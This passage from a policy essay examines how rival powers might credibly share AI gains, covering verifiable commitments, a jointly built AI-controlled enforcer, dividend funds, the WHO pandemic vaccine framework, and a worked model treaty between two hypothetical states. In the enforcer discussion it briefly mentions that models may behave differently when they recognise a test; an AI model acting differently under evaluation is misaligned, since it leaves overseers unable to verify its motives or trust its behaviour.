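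For this to work, the other power has to confirm that the AI does what its owner claims, which means inspecting software instead of weapons. It also has to know that the owner can't remove the AI. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that a user who makes a commitment by changing an agent's weights so that it takes some action could still shut the agent down. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use". A state could presumably use it to bind itself to carry out a threat as well as to share its gains.

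The most ambitious proposal is for the two powers to jointly build an enforcer, an AI-controlled military strong enough to deter either of them. Both would help design it, so they could inspect it together before it had any weapons. Forethought notes that nobody could build a world police force in the past because it would have been the most valuable thing anyone could seize, and argues that an AI's motives could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify. That looks optimistic while testers still struggle to tell whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. If the inspectors misjudged the AI's motives, the two powers would have armed a system they did not understand.

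A milder version is to merge functions gradually, as European countries did with trade policy and, for many of them, currency. Some researchers have proposed that rival powers develop frontier AI jointly for the same reason. It is much easier for the parties to see whether a shared institution is operating than to find a secret project. Members can still leave, as Britain left the European Union in 2020, but leaving is slow and expensive. Balanced growth and partial merging seem the best places to start, because governments have long experience with both.

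### Countries with no way to retaliate

Most countries have no frontier AI industry, so they can't respond to a broken promise by racing to develop it themselves. According to Dennis and colleagues, such a country could end up worse off than if nobody had promised it anything, because it might have planned around the benefits. They recommend that credible assurances accompany any commitment, that recipients help design it, and that leading states begin with low-risk help such as digital infrastructure, partly to build trust. This is sensible, but a state's record of funding broadband is weak evidence that it would share much larger gains.

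Their report also describes a more concrete safeguard. A group of governments could set up a fund that buys shares in companies throughout the AI supply chain and distributes the dividends internationally. The fund would become more valuable as AI companies did, which is probably when other countries would need the money most. Recipients would depend much less on a later government's generosity, but someone would have to pay for the shares now.

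The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, has looked at what recipients could offer in return. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines redistribution and technology transfer with measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. A country that helps to control dangerous AI could withdraw that help if the payments stopped. Both sides would need to check each other's conduct, and Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that whether states can reach such agreements may depend on how verifiable the agreements are.

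### The pandemic precedent

The closest working precedent comes from vaccines, where poorer countries do have something to withhold. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu because it expected companies to use them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. In 2011 the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in response.

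Under the framework, a vaccine maker that wants samples from the WHO's laboratory network signs a contract and chooses at least two commitments from a list. It can promise to donate 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it comes off the production line, or to reserve 10% for the WHO at affordable prices. Both percentages are negotiable between 5% and 20%. The company owes the vaccine once the WHO's Director-General declares a flu pandemic. Flu companies also together pay about $28 million a year, whether or not there is a pandemic.

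The yearly payments have given the system a regular income, but the promises to supply vaccine remain untested. The last flu pandemic was in 2009, before the framework existed, and the contracts cover only flu, so they didn't apply to COVID-19.

The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO members adopted on 20 May 2025, would extend the idea to other diseases. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO access to 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they produce them. They would donate at least 10% of production, and the WHO could buy the rest of the 20% at affordable prices.

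The Director-General of the World Health Organization decides whether there is a pandemic emergency after hearing non-binding advice from a committee of experts. In July 2022 the Director-General declared an international emergency over mpox although the committee had not reached a consensus. An AI agreement could use the same arrangement to decide whether a capability milestone has been met, because one official who owes nothing under the contract can decide in a day, even when the experts disagree.

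The new terms are not yet in force. PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas, explains that countries can sign the agreement only after adopting an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits. In May 2026 they extended the deadline for the annex by a year, and on 13 November they recommitted to finishing it by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Brazil's ambassador said the latest talks had made considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026).

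Much of the remaining dispute is about enforcement. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes separate proposals from the Africa Group and the European Union. Both include legally binding contracts, but they differ on when a company's obligation to share would begin. Countries also disagree about whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only minimum terms, leaving the WHO to negotiate the rest with each manufacturer. More than 80 states had put forward draft contracts by December 2025. *WHA79* (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that developing countries want companies to sign when they receive a pathogen or its genetic sequence. Once a company has the material it needs, it has less reason to agree.

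Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues that access to pathogens is unreliable leverage because companies can often get the same material elsewhere and it is hard to prove which sample they used. Love would instead enforce sharing when a company seeks permission to sell its product, because governments have more power at that point.

A country without frontier AI can't easily prove how a foreign developer used its citizens' data, but it could require foreign developers to pay into a common fund as a condition of selling AI services in its market, and enforce this in its own courts. Small countries would need to act together, since a developer could afford to leave any one of them. The requirement would also fail against a leader so far ahead that it no longer needed export customers.

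### A model agreement between two powers

No two states have signed a contract to share the gains from AI, but the pieces are available. Suppose two great powers, Arden and Belmar, agree to these terms:

- **Capability trigger.** Payments start the year after either state's AI reaches a named time horizon on an agreed set of tasks. If nobody can settle whether this has happened, they start once the two states' combined output has been 10% above its agreed growth path for a year.
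- **Output schedule.** Each state owes the other 10% of its output above its own growth path, until output is twice the path, and 1% of anything beyond that. Only the difference changes hands.
- **Decider.** Each state appoints two experts, and both approve a fifth at signing. The panel has thirty days to rule on the trigger and also checks the output figures.
- **Expiry.** The agreement ends after twenty years. The rates fall gradually to zero over the last five, so that there is no single date to race towards.
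- **Prepaid stake.** At signing, each state gives a trustee in a third country $500 billion of assets, mostly shares in its own AI and chip companies, along with some computing hardware. If a state stops paying, the other gets its stake.

The most debatable choice is who decides. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would give the decisions to an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China. This reflects who has the power, but a council of two can deadlock whenever its members disagree. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, prefer a network of national AI safety institutes that could pause development above a threshold of training compute. That suits a safety treaty, where the question is whether a model is too dangerous. For payments, a small panel with a deadline,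 backed up by a trigger based on AI output, should be enough.

Suppose that each state's growth path has reached $20 trillion a year when the payments start.

| Outcome | Arden's output | Belmar's output | Yearly payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow lead | $26 trillion | $24 trillion | Arden pays $200 billion |
| Decisive lead | $100 trillion | $20 trillion | Arden pays $2.6 trillion |
| No clear leader | $30 trillion | $30 trillion | None |

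With a **narrow lead**, Arden would owe $2 trillion over ten years at this rate. If its stake has doubled in value, leaving the agreement would immediately cost it $1 trillion. Paying would then be the better choice if Belmar could impose just another $100 billion a year in losses, about 0.4% of Arden's output, through reduced trade and other retaliation. That seems achievable while the two economies still depend on each other. Domestic politics may be a greater threat to the agreement. If Arden were the United States, Congress would have to approve annual payments to a rival of nearly three times what the country spent on all foreign aid in 2023.

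If Arden gains a **decisive lead**, it owes $26 trillion over ten years. Even if it forfeits a stake that has grown tenfold to $5 trillion, it saves $21 trillion by refusing to pay, and it has little left to fear from Belmar. The agreement probably fails, and Belmar gets at most the stake. Western governments' freeze of about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022 showed that foreign custodians can withhold a great power's assets, but also that this may not change its behavior. Arden could also cancel the shares, since its law governs the companies. The hardware would be safer, unless Arden could intimidate the country holding it.

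Belmar could ask for a larger stake at signing, but would have to deposit the same amount itself. It might do better to bargain for limits on how the winner may use its AI, because Arden would find those easier to honour than paying $2.6 trillion a year.

With **no clear leader**, the panel might split over whose system crossed the threshold first, or whether either did. The disagreement wouldn't matter much, because the output trigger starts the payments anyway and the two debts cancel. A state could still cheat on its statistics. If Belmar understated its output by 2%, or $600 billion, it would gain $60 billion that year, which is worth disputing but probably not worth ending the agreement over. A larger problem is that a third power might have collected most of the gains, and the agreement between Arden and Belmar wouldn't insure them against that.
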